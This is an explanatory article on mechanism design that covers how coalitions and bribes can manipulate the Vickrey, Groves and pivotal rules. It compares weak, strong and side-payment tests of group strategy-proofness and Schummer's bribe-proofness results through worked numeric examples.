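# Side payments within coalitions and the group manipulations a mechanism can withstand

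## What is a mechanism, and how can a group of participants manipulate it?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies collective decisions that should depend on facts known only to the people with a stake in the result. For example, a town may have to decide whether a road is worth its cost when only the residents know what the road is worth to them. Similarly, a seller may want a painting to go to whoever values it most, but the bidders would rather not reveal how much they value it. A mechanism is a rule that maps participants' reports to an outcome and to payments. The usual aim is to design the payments so that nobody has a reason to lie.

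Economists worked out how to protect a mechanism against manipulation by one person acting alone in the 1960s and 1970s. Protecting it against groups is harder, because several participants can agree beforehand on what to report. If they can also pay each other, one of them may tell a lie that would otherwise leave them worse off, because someone else in the group makes up the loss. Research on side payments and group manipulation studies how much protection a mechanism can offer against this kind of cooperation.

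### Values, reports and money

Each participant has a value for every possible outcome, which Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, define as the most the person would pay to get that outcome. The designer cannot observe these values and has to rely on reports, which may be false. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that the formal assumption of private values is only that a person's payoff does not depend on anyone else's tastes, so participants may still learn each other's values. Neighbours and business rivals often have a fair idea of them.

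Payoffs are quasi-linear, meaning that a person's payoff is the value they place on the outcome plus any money they receive or minus any money they pay. A resident who values the road at 200 and pays 150 ends up with 50. This makes payoffs comparable across people, as Queen Mary University of London's *Mechanisms with Payments* points out. If Ana gives Ben 10, her payoff falls by 10, his rises by 10, and their total stays the same. Nearly all of the theory of side payments depends on this. Quasi-linearity is an idealisation, and a poor one when the sums are large relative to someone's wealth.

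A mechanism is strategy-proof if no single participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Game theorists say that truth-telling is then a dominant strategy. This is a stronger demand than equilibrium, where honesty only has to be the best reply to other people's equilibrium behaviour. Under a strategy-proof rule a participant needs no opinion at all about what the others will do. (Some authors call the same property "dominant-strategy truthful" or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible".)

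### The second-price auction

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), the economist William Vickrey proposed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 100, 80 and 50 and bid those amounts. The first wins, pays 80 and gains 20, while the other two pay and receive nothing.

The winner cannot do better with another bid. Any bid above 80 still wins at a price of 80, while a bid of 70 loses the painting and the gain of 20. The bidder at 80 cannot do better either, since winning would take a bid above 100 and mean paying 100 for something worth 80. In general, let *b* be the highest bid among the others. The winner pays *b* regardless of their own bid, so winning is worthwhile when one's value exceeds *b* and harmful when it falls short. Bidding one's value therefore wins exactly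 when winning is worthwhile.

The ordinary sealed-bid auction, where winners pay their own bids, has no such property. Bidders there bid less than their values, and to choose how much less, they need to know how many rivals they have and how the rivals' values are distributed. Vickrey worked out the case where all values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With *N* bidders, each bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of their value, so three bidders each offer two-thirds of theirs. Bidders don't need this information under the second-price rule, but Vickrey said several times that this result requires that they not collude.

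### The Groves rule and the pivotal rule

The second-price auction belongs to a much wider family of mechanisms, which Theodore Groves (1973) arrived at in *Incentives in Teams* through a problem inside firms. The head of a conglomerate makes a decision that affects every division, using information from the division managers, and a manager may profit from sending false information. In Groves's solution, the head pays each manager the payoffs the head expects the other divisions to earn, based on the managers' messages, minus a fixed charge. Each manager then cares about the whole firm's result and has no reason to lie.

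The rule is easiest to see with a yes-or-no public project. Green and Laffont, in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, set it up as follows. Each person reports a net value for the project, after subtracting their share of its cost, so that opponents report negative numbers. The project goes ahead if the reports sum to zero or more. Take one person, and write *v* for that person's true value and *S* for the sum of everybody else's reports. A Groves mechanism pays this person *S* + *h* if the project goes ahead and *h* if it does not, where *h* can be any amount that depends only on the others' reports. (A negative amount means that the person pays.)

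Reporting honestly is the person's best choice. Their total payoff is *v* + *S* + *h* with the project and *h* without it. Their report cannot change *S* or *h*, so it affects their payoff only through the decision. They want the project exactly when *v* + *S* is at least zero, and reporting *v* truthfully gets the project approved in exactly those cases.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of a road referendum. Ana values the road at 200 and Ben at 100, while Carol would lose 250 from it. The total is +50, so the road goes ahead. In the simplest Groves mechanism, *h* is zero for everyone. Ana's transfer is 100 − 250, so she pays 150. Ben's is 200 − 250, so he pays 50. Carol receives 300. Each of them ends up with a payoff of 50, which is the total value of the road to the three of them. The rule works because it makes everyone's payoff equal to the group's total, but the town pays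 out 100 more than it takes in.

The pivotal rule, which the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, fixes the expense by setting *h* to −*S* when the others' reports sum to zero or more, and to zero otherwise. A person then pays only if their report changes the decision, and the payment equals the net value that the others put on the decision that would have been made without that report. Without Ana, the reports sum to −150 and the road fails, so Ana pays 150. Without Ben, they sum to −50, so Ben pays 50. Without Carol, the road would go ahead anyway, so Carol pays nothing. Ana and Ben each have a net gain of 50, and the town collects 200.

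Brown University's *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025) shows that the second-price auction is the pivotal rule for a single good. Without the winner, the painting would go to the runner-up, who values it at 80, so the winner pays 80.

A designer who dislikes something about these rules has few alternatives. Green and Laffont's theorem, which Shoham and Leyton-Brown prove in their textbook, is that if people may hold any values, Groves mechanisms are the only rules that are both strategy-proof and efficient (always leading to the outcome with the greatest total value). The town also cannot simply hand the 200 back, because the prospect of a rebate changes what people want to report.

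### Coalitions, joint misreports and side payments

A coalition is a group of participants who coordinate their reports. The coalition makes a joint misreport when at least one member reports falsely as part of the plan.

Such a group can manipulate the rule because of the same feature that protects it against individuals. Given the decision, a person's payment depends on other people's reports, not their own. Suppose Ana alone overstates her value by 50 and reports 250. Her own bill stays at 150, but Ben's falls from 50 to zero, because the road would now go ahead without him. Ana gains nothing from this, but she and Ben can agree to overstate together, so that each lowers the other's bill. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example, both overstate by 50, so Ana reports 250 and Ben 150. The road still goes ahead, Ana pays 100, Ben pays nothing, and each of them is 50 better off. If they both report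 250, neither pays anything.

Ana and Ben's lie helps them both, so neither needs to pay the other. Other lies help one member and hurt another, and those need a side payment, which is money that passes between coalition members outside the mechanism. Carol can use one to stop the road. Suppose Ben, who wants the road, reports −100. The reports now sum to −150 and the road fails, so Ben's payoff drops from 50 to zero. Carol's report changes the decision, so she pays the mechanism 100, which is better for her than losing 250.

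| Payoff before side payments | Ana | Ben | Carol | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 50 | 50 | −250 | yes |
| Ana reports 250, Ben 150 | 100 | 100 | −250 | yes |
| Ben reports −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 | no |

Ben would never agree to the last row without payment, because he loses 50 from it. But Carol gains 150, so if she pays Ben 100, both end up 50 better off than if they had been honest. Ana loses her road, and the town makes the wrong decision. When members can pay each other, what the group can do is limited only by its total payoff, rather than by each member's own payoff. Formal tests for group manipulation differ on whether they allow such payments.

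The auction falls in between. If the runner-up bids 40 instead of 80, the price drops to 50 and the winner saves 30 at the seller's expense. The runner-up neither gains nor loses from this, so a small share of the 30 is enough to give that bidder a reason to do it.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that whenever a group faces an inefficient outcome, some set of side payments would make every member prefer the efficient one. Side payments can be harmless, but they cause trouble when the people paying each other are only some of those the decision affects, or when the money they save would otherwise have gone to the designer.

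### Early warnings

Vickrey saw part of this in the 1961 paper. The top bidder and a corrupt agent of the seller could show the second bidder the winning bid and offer "a quieting douceur", a bribe to keep silent while the sale goes through at the third-highest bid. Vickrey thought this would be a serious disadvantage of the method if nobody could prevent it. In the same paper, Vickrey describes a marketing agency that buys from many suppliers under a related payment rule, and observes that two suppliers could raise their combined receipts by merging. A merged firm is a nearly perfect coalition, since its parts share all their money.

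Groves's model of the firm assumes that each manager plays non-cooperatively, but Green and Laffont name Groves, Vickrey, Elaine Bennett and David Conn among those who soon realised that coalitions could manipulate rules of this type. Bennett and Conn (1977), in *The group incentive properties of mechanisms for the provision of public goods*, proved that protection against groups fails as soon as pairs can form. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, called this vulnerability to coalitions "a well known fact".

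### How capable a coalition to assume

The basic theory favors the coalition by assuming that its members know each other's values, keep their promises, and can transfer money among themselves without losing any to legal fees, taxes or the risk of discovery. Later models drop the first assumption by allowing asymmetric information within the group.

The promises matter because, under a strategy-proof rule, an honest report is always at least as good for a member as the agreed lie, whatever the partners do. Once Carol has paid Ben 100, his best move is to report +100, get the road, and keep the bribe. Green and Laffont admit that real coalitions may have this problem, but they assume enforcement anyway and call this "the most pessimistic stance". The assumption is reasonable for proving that a mechanism is safe, because a rule that withstands this coalition withstands every weaker one. But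 a rule that fails against a perfectly informed and perfectly loyal group may still withstand a real one.

A real group also faces a risk from outsiders' reports. If Carol's loss from the road were 380 instead of 250, Ana and Ben would still get the road built by reporting 250 and 150, but Ana would pay 230 for something worth 200 to her, and Ben would pay 130 for something worth 100 to him. Honest reports would have stopped the road and cost them nothing. The worst-case tests don't count this risk in a mechanism's favor. They require honesty to be the group's best policy against every possible set of outside reports, so a mechanism fails if lying benefits the group for even one set.

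## How does the test change when members of a group can pay each other?

The designer of the road referendum has to guard against Ben and Carol's lie only if people can pay each other. Economists have three tests of whether a rule is safe against groups, and each requires the rule to make a different set of joint lies unprofitable.

### Three tests on the same gains

For a given coalition, with its members' true values and everyone else's reports fixed, let *gᵢ* be member *i*'s gain from a joint misreport. This is *i*'s payoff from the mechanism when the coalition lies minus *i*'s payoff when the whole coalition is honest. It excludes payments between members. In the bribery example, Ben's gain is −50 and Carol's is 150.

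- A rule is weakly group strategy-proof if no joint misreport makes every *gᵢ* positive.
- It is strongly group strategy-proof if no joint misreport makes at least one *gᵢ* positive and none negative.
- It is group strategy-proof with side payments if no joint misreport makes the sum of the *gᵢ* positive.

Each condition has to hold for every coalition, all true values and all reports by people outside the coalition. Ben and Carol's lie violates only the last condition. The road rule also violates the other two, because Ana and Ben can gain 50 each by overstating their values together.

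A weakly group strategy-proof rule only has to stop lies that benefit every member of the group, while a strongly group strategy-proof rule also has to stop lies that benefit some members and leave others indifferent. *Group Strategyproofness in Queueing Models* (Mitra and Mutuswami, 2006) defines both, but many authors drop the adjective. Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, use "group strategyproofness" for the strong property, while Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2006), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, use "coalitional strategyproofness" for the weak one. Confusingly, Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, call a rule that fails the weak test "strongly group manipulable".

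In voting, the distinction between the weak and strong tests often doesn't matter. If no voter is ever indifferent between two outcomes, any lie that changes the result leaves each member of the coalition either better or worse off, so the two tests give the same answer. Barberà and colleagues note that the distinction becomes essential once private goods are involved. Indifference is common in that setting, since a losing bidder, for example, gets zero from every losing bid.

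Some versions of the test also limit the size of the coalition. Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, call a rule *t*-truthful if it passes the side-payment test against coalitions of at most *t* members. Size can also matter without payments. Schoppmann (2009), in *Collusion-Resistant Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, constructs a rule for three people that passes the strong test against every pair but fails it against all three together.

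### Why only the sum matters

The side-payment test doesn't need to specify who pays whom, because payments that leave every member better off exist exactly when the members' gains have a positive sum.

Member *i* receives *tᵢ* from the rest of the coalition, and a negative *tᵢ* means that *i* pays. The money comes from inside the coalition, so the *tᵢ* add up to zero. Member *i*'s net gain is *gᵢ* + *tᵢ*.

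If every net gain is positive, their sum is positive. The payments cancel in that sum, so the sum of the gains *gᵢ* is also positive.

Suppose the gains of a coalition with *k* members add up to a positive amount *G*. If each member *i* receives *tᵢ* = *G*/*k* − *gᵢ*, the payments add up to *G* − *G* = 0, so the group can fund them itself, and every member ends up *G*/*k* better off. For Ben and Carol, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. Ben receives 50 − (−50) = 100, as he did in the referendum, and each of them nets 50.

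The equal split is only the simplest division. Carol and Ben both come out ahead if she pays him any amount between 50 and 150, so the rule fails whichever amount they agree on. The proof does depend on quasi-linear payoffs, because the payments would not cancel if a dollar were worth more to Ben than to Carol.

A coalition whose members can pay each other behaves like one person with several values. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) defines resistance to collusion as a condition on a cartel's total payoff, regardless of whether some members lose. Le Breton and Zaporozhets point out that without such payments, a coalition cannot take the sum of its members' payoffs as its objective, because one member's gain does not make up for another's loss.

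The lie may also benefit the group whatever the outsiders report. In a three-person example from *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026), the third person reports either −6 or 10. By lying, the other two raise their total from 1 to 6 if the report is −6 and from 3 to 4 if it is 10, so they can agree on the lie before they know the third person's report.

If every *gᵢ* is positive, then at least one is positive and none is negative. If at least one is positive and none is negative, the sum is positive. Any lie that makes a rule fail the weak test therefore makes it fail the strong test, and any lie that makes it fail the strong test makes it fail the side-payment test. So a rule that is group strategy-proof with side payments is strongly group strategy-proof, and a strongly group strategy-proof rule is weakly group strategy-proof. Each of the three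 properties also implies strategy-proofness, because a coalition can have just one member, and all three conditions then say that this person cannot gain by lying.

Payments make more lies workable for the group, and the designer has to make each of them unprofitable. Under the weak test, a lie by a group of ten must satisfy ten conditions at once, one for each member. With payments, it must satisfy only one condition, on the group's total payoff.

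Bribe-proofness is narrower than the side-payment test because it considers only one participant paying one other. Reallocation-proofness is stricter because it lets a coalition exchange goods as well as money.

### A lie that costs nothing

Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value a painting at 10, 8 and 3. If they bid honestly, the top bidder wins, pays 8 and gains 2, and the others get nothing. If the runner-up bids 3 instead, the top bidder pays 3 and gains 7, which is 5 more than with honest bids, while the runner-up still gets 0.

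With this lie, the auction fails the strong test because one member gains and none loses. It also fails the side-payment test because the members' gains sum to 5. If they split this equally, the winner pays the other member 2.50, and each is 2.50 better off than with honest bids.

The auction nevertheless passes the weak test, because no coalition can make all its members better off. In a coalition of two or more, at most one member can win the painting. The others get a payoff of zero, and honest bidding never gives anyone less than that, so they cannot gain. A coalition of one cannot gain either, because the auction is strategy-proof.

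This is not very reassuring, since the auction passes the weak test only because the test treats members who are indifferent to a manipulation as unwilling to join it.

The same thing happens in queues. Mitra and Mutuswami study people waiting for a single server, each with a private cost per unit of waiting time. An efficient rule serves them in order of waiting cost, highest first. For three people, they give a rule in which the person at the front pays the person at the back the middle person's reported cost. If the true costs are 6, 4 and 1, the front person pays 4. If the middle person reported 2 instead, they would keep their place and be no better or worse off, but the front person would pay 2 less and the back person would receive 2 less.

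Mitra and Mutuswami prove that this rule passes the weak test, always balances its budget and always puts people in the efficient order. They also prove that no efficient queueing rule can pass the strong test without sometimes running a deficit. Their proof uses an observation that is useful well beyond queues. If I can change my report without changing my own place or payment, and the change alters what you pay, then the two of us can manipulate the rule, because one of my two reports is better for you and I am equally well off with either. A strongly group strategy-proof rule must therefore keep your payment fixed whenever a change in my report makes no difference to me. Efficient strategy-proof rules have trouble doing this because each person's payment depends on what the others report.

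### Sharing a cost equally

Moulin and Shenker ask who should get access to a network and how the users should divide its cost. They compare an efficient rule with a family of rules that cover the cost exactly.

The efficient rule is a Groves mechanism, so a user who overstates her value can lower another user's bill without changing her own, much as Ana could lower Ben's. She can do this alone, and, as Moulin and Shenker point out, whoever funds the network covers the difference.

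This rule also fails the weak test. Suppose the network costs 3 for one user, 5 for two and 6 for three, and the users value access at 4, 1.20 and 1.20. If everyone reports honestly, only the user who values access at 4 is connected. If the other two both report 4, all three get access at a price of 1 each, and the two who lied gain 0.20 each. Here they do need to trust each other, because a user who lied alone would pay 1.80 for access worth 1.20 to them.

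The rules that cover the cost exactly do much better. In the simplest of them, everyone who gets the service pays an equal share. The mechanism starts with all the participants and divides the cost by their number. Anyone who reported less than that share drops out, which raises the share for those who remain. This repeats until everyone left is willing to pay, or nobody is left.

The equal-share rule passes the strong test because a coalition can lower the price only if one of its members buys at a loss. Let *p* be the final share when everybody is honest (infinite if nobody gets the service), and let *p′* be the final share after some coalition lies. Shares only rise from round to round, so anyone who drops out early would also have refused the final share. So with honest reports, the people who get the service are exactly those who value it at *p* or more.

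If *p′* is at least as high as *p*, nobody gains from the lie. People who were already buying pay no less than before, and people who were not buying value the service at less than *p*.

If *p′* is lower than *p*, more people get the service after the lie, and at least one of them must value it at less than *p′*. If they all valued it at *p′* or more, none of them would have dropped out under honest reports, because the share cannot exceed *p′* while they are all present. The honest share would then have been *p′* or less, which contradicts the assumption that *p* is higher than *p′*.

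So somebody is paying *p′* for a service worth less than that to them. This person must be a member of the coalition, because outsiders report honestly and would have dropped out. Under honest reporting, that member would have had a payoff of at least zero, so every lie that helps one member hurts another.

Moulin and Shenker prove the result for any way of dividing the cost in which nobody's share goes up when more people join. Such divisions exist whenever adding a user to a larger group costs no more than adding the same user to a smaller one. They also prove a converse for strongly group strategy-proof rules that cover their cost exactly, never pay anyone to join, never leave an honest participant worse off, and admit anybody who reports a high enough value. Every such rule gives everyone the same payoffs as some rule that uses such a division. These rules sacrifice efficiency, because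 a rule that always covers its cost exactly must sometimes turn away people worth serving.

The proof assumes that a person whose value equals the share gets the service. Suppose instead that such people drop out, and that two people with values of 50 and 60 consider a service that costs 100. The person at 50 drops out, and the other then faces a share of 100 and drops out too. If the person at 50 reports 51, both get the service for 50 each. The person at 60 gains 10 and the person at 50 is no worse off, so the rule fails the strong test. Juarez (2013), in *Group strategyproof cost sharing*, finds which rules are group strategy-proof under each of the two conventions.

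### One cent against 99 dollars

Goldberg and Hartline use the equal-share rule to argue that even the strong test is too easy to pass. In their example, a service costs $100. Of a hundred people, one values it at $0.99, ninety-eight value it at $1, and one values it at $100.

If everyone reports honestly, each person's share starts at $1, and the person willing to pay only $0.99 drops out. The share for the other ninety-nine rises to about $1.01, so the ninety-eight people willing to pay $1 drop out too. The last person faces the whole $100 bill and is only just willing to pay it. Everyone's payoff is zero.

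If the person who values the service at $0.99 reports $1 instead, all hundred people accept the initial share of $1. The person who lied pays $1 for something worth $0.99 to them and is a cent worse off. The person who values it at $100 is $99 better off, and nobody else gains or loses.

The mechanism passes the strong test here because one member of the pair loses. But any payment between one cent and $99 from the other member would make both better off. Their combined gain is $98.99, or about $49.50 each if they split it equally.

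This manipulation is unusual because the lie harms nobody. The service is worth a total of $198.99 to the hundred people, so connecting all of them creates a surplus of $98.99, while the honest outcome creates none. The pair gains from surplus that the rule would otherwise waste. A rule can therefore fail the side-payment test because of a deal that benefits society, as well as because of a harmful one like Ben and Carol's.

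| Rule | Weak test | Strong test | Side-payment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal rule for a public project | fails | fails | fails |
| Second-price auction | passes | fails | fails |
| Equal cost shares | passes | passes | fails |
| Fixed price, with enough units for everybody | passes | passes | passes |

The last row shows that some rules pass all three tests. If a seller posts a price in advance and has enough units for everyone, no person's report affects anyone else. Each coalition member does best by buying when the price is below their value, so no *gᵢ* can be positive, and neither can the sum.

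### What happens when the mechanism flips a coin

If a designer chooses at random between several strategy-proof rules, the lottery is also strategy-proof, because an honest report is best whichever rule the designer draws. However, Goldberg and Hartline show that a lottery over rules that each pass the strong group test can fail that test.

A seller has two bidders, Ann and Bob, and a copy of the good for each. In one auction, Ann's price is always 10, and Bob's price is 10 if Ann agrees to buy and 1 if she does not. This auction is strongly group strategy-proof because Bob cannot affect Ann's price, and Ann can lower Bob's price only by refusing a purchase that would have left her better off. A bid of exactly 10 from Ann must count as a refusal. Otherwise, if she valued the good at 10, she could lower Bob's price without making herself worse off. The other auction is the same with the roles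 reversed.

Now the seller flips a fair coin to choose the auction, and both bidders value the good at 11. If they bid honestly, each buys at 10 and gains 1. If they both bid 2, then in the auction where Ann's price is fixed, she gets nothing and Bob buys at 1, gaining 10. In the other auction, Ann gains 10 and Bob gets nothing. Each therefore gains (0 + 10)/2 = 5 on average, instead of 1, so the lottery fails even the weak test if we compare average payoffs.

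The lie changes Ann's and Bob's payoffs by −1 and 9 in one auction, and by 9 and −1 in the other. Each auction passes the strong test because one of them loses. But when the auction is chosen by a coin flip, each has an equal chance of losing 1 or gaining 9, so both gain 4 on average without a side payment.

This cannot happen under the side-payment test. Both auctions fail it, since the gains add up to 8 in each. If both had passed, no lie could have given the coalition a positive total gain in either auction, so the average of those totals could not have been positive either. That average equals the total of the members' average gains, so the lottery would have passed too. In contrast, the condition that someone must lose if someone else gains can hold in both auctions and still fail in the lottery.

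Adding randomness can also make a failing rule technically pass the test. Goldberg and Hartline modify the second-price auction so that, with some small probability, the seller abandons it and offers a randomly chosen bidder a random price. In the auction with values 10, 8 and 3, a runner-up who bids 3 now risks missing an offer at a price such as 5. This creates a tiny expected loss for a member of the coalition, so the modified auction is strongly group strategy-proof in expectation. The winner can still expect to save nearly 5. Goldberg and Hartline doubt that the modified auction is much harder to rig than the ordinary one, and they take this as evidence against the test.

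Even this result assumes that the coalition does not randomize. With values of 10, 9 and 1, the top two bidders can each draw a bid at random between 1 and 2. Each then wins half the time and pays at most 2, so the first gains at least 4 on average and the second at least 3.50. Both do better than the 1 and 0 they would get from honest bidding, again without paying each other.

### Which test is the right one?

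Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, defends the strong test on practical grounds. Side deals leave a trail that antitrust authorities can follow relatively easily, so suppliers may well avoid them, and a buyer then needs to guard only against coordinated reports. This argument fits firms bidding for public contracts better than residents of a small town, who aren't watched by an antitrust authority. It is also weak when the necessary payment is a cent.

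A more fundamental objection is that the usual side-payment tests assume complete trust between the colluders. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024) call the tests "too strict" for this reason. Their paper, *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, studies fees on blockchains, where the miner who processes transactions can collude with the users who pay for them.

In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, the protocol sets a price of 10 for an item that a buyer values at 5. If both are honest, there is no sale and neither gains anything. But if the seller secretly refunds 6, the buyer gains 1 and the seller gains 4. Their total gain is positive, so the protocol fails a test that looks only at the group's total. However, a buyer who values the item at 20 can pretend to value it at 5 and collect the same refund. This buyer gains 16 instead of 10, and the seller gets 4 instead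 of 10. A seller who foresees this may never offer refunds. Ferreira and colleagues therefore count a collusive scheme as a threat only if its members have no reason to cheat within it and each expects to benefit.

Others argue that colluders will break their promises. *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) concedes that groups can manipulate its budgeting rule, but points out that at least one member of any such group would gain by abandoning the plan, so the group may never form. Le Breton and Zaporozhets similarly say that a rule's failure on the weak test should be "examined with caution" if the deviating members would themselves deviate again.

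How much a deal depends on trust varies with the rule. Ben is strongly tempted to take Carol's bribe and then report honestly, but the runner-up in the second-price auction has no such temptation. The runner-up values the painting at 8, so as long as the top bidder bids 10, they get zero from any losing bid and lose money on any winning one. In that auction, only the runner-up, who is waiting to be paid, has to rely on a promise.

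Goldberg and Hartline hold that the no-payment tests are too weak. Those tests assume that a member who gains will not compensate one who loses, and the $100 example shows how little compensation it can take. They also see a practical advantage in the stricter test. If no lie raises the group's total, its members have nothing to bargain over, so the designer doesn't need a theory of how coalitions bargain or enforce their deals.

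Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025) observe in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* that researchers have often relaxed the test because it is so difficult to design mechanisms that withstand colluders who share money and goods freely. That difficulty is a fair reason to study a weaker property, but it isn't evidence of whether real groups pay each other.

Where there is no money, the weak and strong tests are the natural ones, and some researchers have extended them to measure how much a coalition can gain. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) measures the factor by which a coalition can raise its members' payoffs under rules that divide goods without payments. Under the strong version, where one member gains and the others must not lose, this factor has no upper limit for the rule in which people take turns picking items, even for coalitions of two.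 A yes-or-no test would not distinguish that rule from one under which a group could gain only a tiny amount.

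## Which rules survive when one participant can bribe another?

Large conspiracies are hard to run because every member has to learn the others' values, agree on a plan and keep it secret, so a designer might reasonably worry only about pairs. In *Manipulation through Bribes*, Schummer (2000) asks which rules are safe when one participant can pay another to lie. Schummer argues that two people who can coordinate their lies can also pay each other.

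A rule is bribe-proof if one person can never pay another to misreport in a way that leaves both better off. Let *gᵢ* and *gⱼ* be the gains of persons *i* and *j*, before any bribe, when *i* alone misreports. As in any coalition with side payments, a bribe can make both better off exactly when *gᵢ* + *gⱼ* is positive. A bribe-proof rule must therefore keep this sum at zero or below for every pair, every misreport by one of them and all true values. The definition also lets *i* and *j* be the same person, so every bribe-proof rule is strategy-proof.

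In Schummer's test, only the person who takes the bribe lies. That makes it easier to pass than Goldberg and Hartline's 2-truthfulness, where both members of the pair may lie. This strengthens an impossibility theorem, because a rule that fails the easier test also fails the harder one. Schummer also doesn't require the rule to be efficient or to balance its budget. The only assumption that makes bribery easier is the usual one that the briber pays and the other person lies as agreed.

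### Why the briber's payoff has to be flat

Suppose Ben values the road at 40 instead of 100, while Ana still values it at 200 and Carol would still lose 250. The reports sum to −10, so the road fails. Under the pivotal rule, Carol pays 240 because her report changes the outcome, and Ben's payoff is zero. If Ben reports −100 instead, the road still fails and his payoff is still zero, but Carol pays only 100. She saves 140, and any share of that will persuade Ben to lie.

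Suppose everyone's report except Ben's is fixed. Ben's report then selects from a menu of outcomes, each with a payment attached. If the rule is strategy-proof, an honest report gets him the option he likes best. If it is also bribe-proof, the same report must maximise the sum of his payoff and Carol's, because otherwise Carol could bribe him to lie and both would gain. Both conditions must hold whatever Ben's true value is. Schummer shows that, under fairly mild conditions, they can hold only if Carol's payoff doesn't depend on Ben's report.

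The proof first shows that Carol's payoff changes continuously with Ben's value. Under any strategy-proof rule, a person's own payoff changes continuously with their value. If Ben's value for each outcome changes by at most a cent, he could keep his old report and be at most a cent worse off, so his honest payoff cannot drop by more than that. Under a bribe-proof rule, honesty also maximises the pair's total payoff, so the same reasoning shows that the total is continuous in Ben's value. Carol's payoff is the total minus Ben's, so it is continuous too.

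The next step is easiest when there are only finitely many outcomes. For any value Ben might have, one or more items on the menu are his favourites, and every other item is worse for him by some margin. If his value were very slightly different, he would still choose one of these favourites. He can therefore act as if his value were slightly different without being worse off. If doing so helped Carol even a little, she would bribe him to do it. So Carol's payoff at Ben's true value must be at least as high as it is at all nearby values.

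This holds at every value Ben could have, which means that every point is a local maximum of Carol's payoff. A continuous function with that property is constant, as long as the possible values are connected, meaning that one can move gradually from any of them to any other. (Continuity matters here. A function that equals 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else also has a local maximum at every point.)

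The pivotal rule passes the first step but fails the second. Carol's payoff is −250 whenever Ben reports 50 or more. As his report falls from 50 to −200, her payoff rises steadily from −250 to zero. Within that range, she has a reason to pay him to report less.

Schummer proves the same result for infinitely many outcomes if people's values can change smoothly from one possible value to another, with the worth of each outcome changing at a definite and limited rate along the way.

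The rule must therefore give everybody their favourite among all the results it could ever produce. Take any result that the rule would produce if everyone reported differently. Changing the other people's reports to those does not affect Ben's payoff. He could then bring about that result by changing his own report, but strategy-proofness means that honesty is at least as good for him. Schummer calls such rules all-dictatorial. They withstand groups of any size, with any payments, because no member can gain from anything the group does. On these domains, a rule that prevents single bribes also prevents every other kind of collusion.

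### What can still vary

An all-dictatorial rule can still respond to reports, provided that people don't disagree about the things it varies. Schummer gives the example of two people in neighbouring offices, each with an air conditioner. The second person's is quiet. The first person's is noisy, and running it lowers the second person's payoff by 1. Each privately knows how much they value having their own machine on.

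The rule lets the second person decide whether to run the quiet machine, and lets the first person run the noisy one by paying the second person 1. All four combinations of on and off can occur. Neither person's payoff depends on what the other reports, because the first person doesn't care about the quiet machine and the payment exactly compensates the second person for the noise. So neither has a reason to bribe the other. The rule is also efficient, because the noisy machine runs only when it is worth at least 1 to the first person.

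This depends on the designer knowing that the noise costs exactly 1. Suppose it costs 3, and the first person values the noisy machine at 1.50. The first person pays 1, runs the machine and gains 0.50, while the second receives 1 in compensation and is still 2 worse off. The second person would pay 1 to have the first report a lower value. The designer can't ask the second person how bad the noise is and set the compensation accordingly, because the second person would gain by exaggerating.

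Schummer's last theorem covers domains where such private disagreement is always possible, meaning that for any valuation a person might have, and any outcome, another possible valuation ranks that outcome higher relative to all the rest. On a connected domain of this kind, with finitely many outcomes or smoothly varying values, a bribe-proof rule must be constant, with the same outcome and payments whatever people report.

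If no participant's payoff can depend on another's report, the rule must always choose the same outcome. Suppose instead that Ana can switch the rule between outcomes *X* and *Y* by changing her report. Give her a valuation under which she strictly prefers *Y* to everything else she could get, and give Ben one under which he strictly prefers *X*. Ben gets *X* when Ana reports in favour of it, and his payoff can't depend on her report, so he must get *X* even when she wants *Y*. By the same reasoning, Ana must get *Y* even when Ben wants *X*. The rule can't choose both, so Ana can't switch the outcome.

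In *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, Mizukami (2003) reaches the same conclusion under a weaker richness condition and without assuming either finitely many outcomes or smooth values. So the result does not seem to depend on Schummer's technical assumptions.

All of this assumes that the briber knows enough to find the right person and the right lie. Schummer notes that a partial result still holds if people know only their neighbours' values, in which case each person's payoff must not depend on the neighbours' reports. However, Jacques Crémer found Groves mechanisms that withstand manipulation by pairs who know nothing about each other.

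### Taxes, fees and other leaks

Bribery can still be harmful when money is difficult to move. Schummer considers a briber who sends *b* when only *λb* arrives, perhaps because of fees or because the recipient discounts the bribe for the risk of getting caught. Every result still holds for any *λ* above zero.

The reason is visible in Ben and Carol's deal. Ben loses nothing by reporting −100, so he doesn't need much. If 99 per cent of the bribe disappeared on the way, Carol could still send 100 and Ben would still end up 1 ahead. The proof works by finding people who are indifferent, or almost indifferent, between two reports. A leak makes it more expensive to buy a costly favour, but it doesn't protect a rule against favours that cost nothing. (A fixed cost per deal would be more useful to the designer, because it would at least deter bribes whose total gain is smaller than the cost.)

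Leaks in side payments deter bribery more when the favour cannot be made small. Sports tournaments are an example, since a player either throws a match or doesn't. In *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024) study rules that turn match results into each player's probability of winning the tournament. Their basic fairness requirement is that a player who beats everybody wins for certain.

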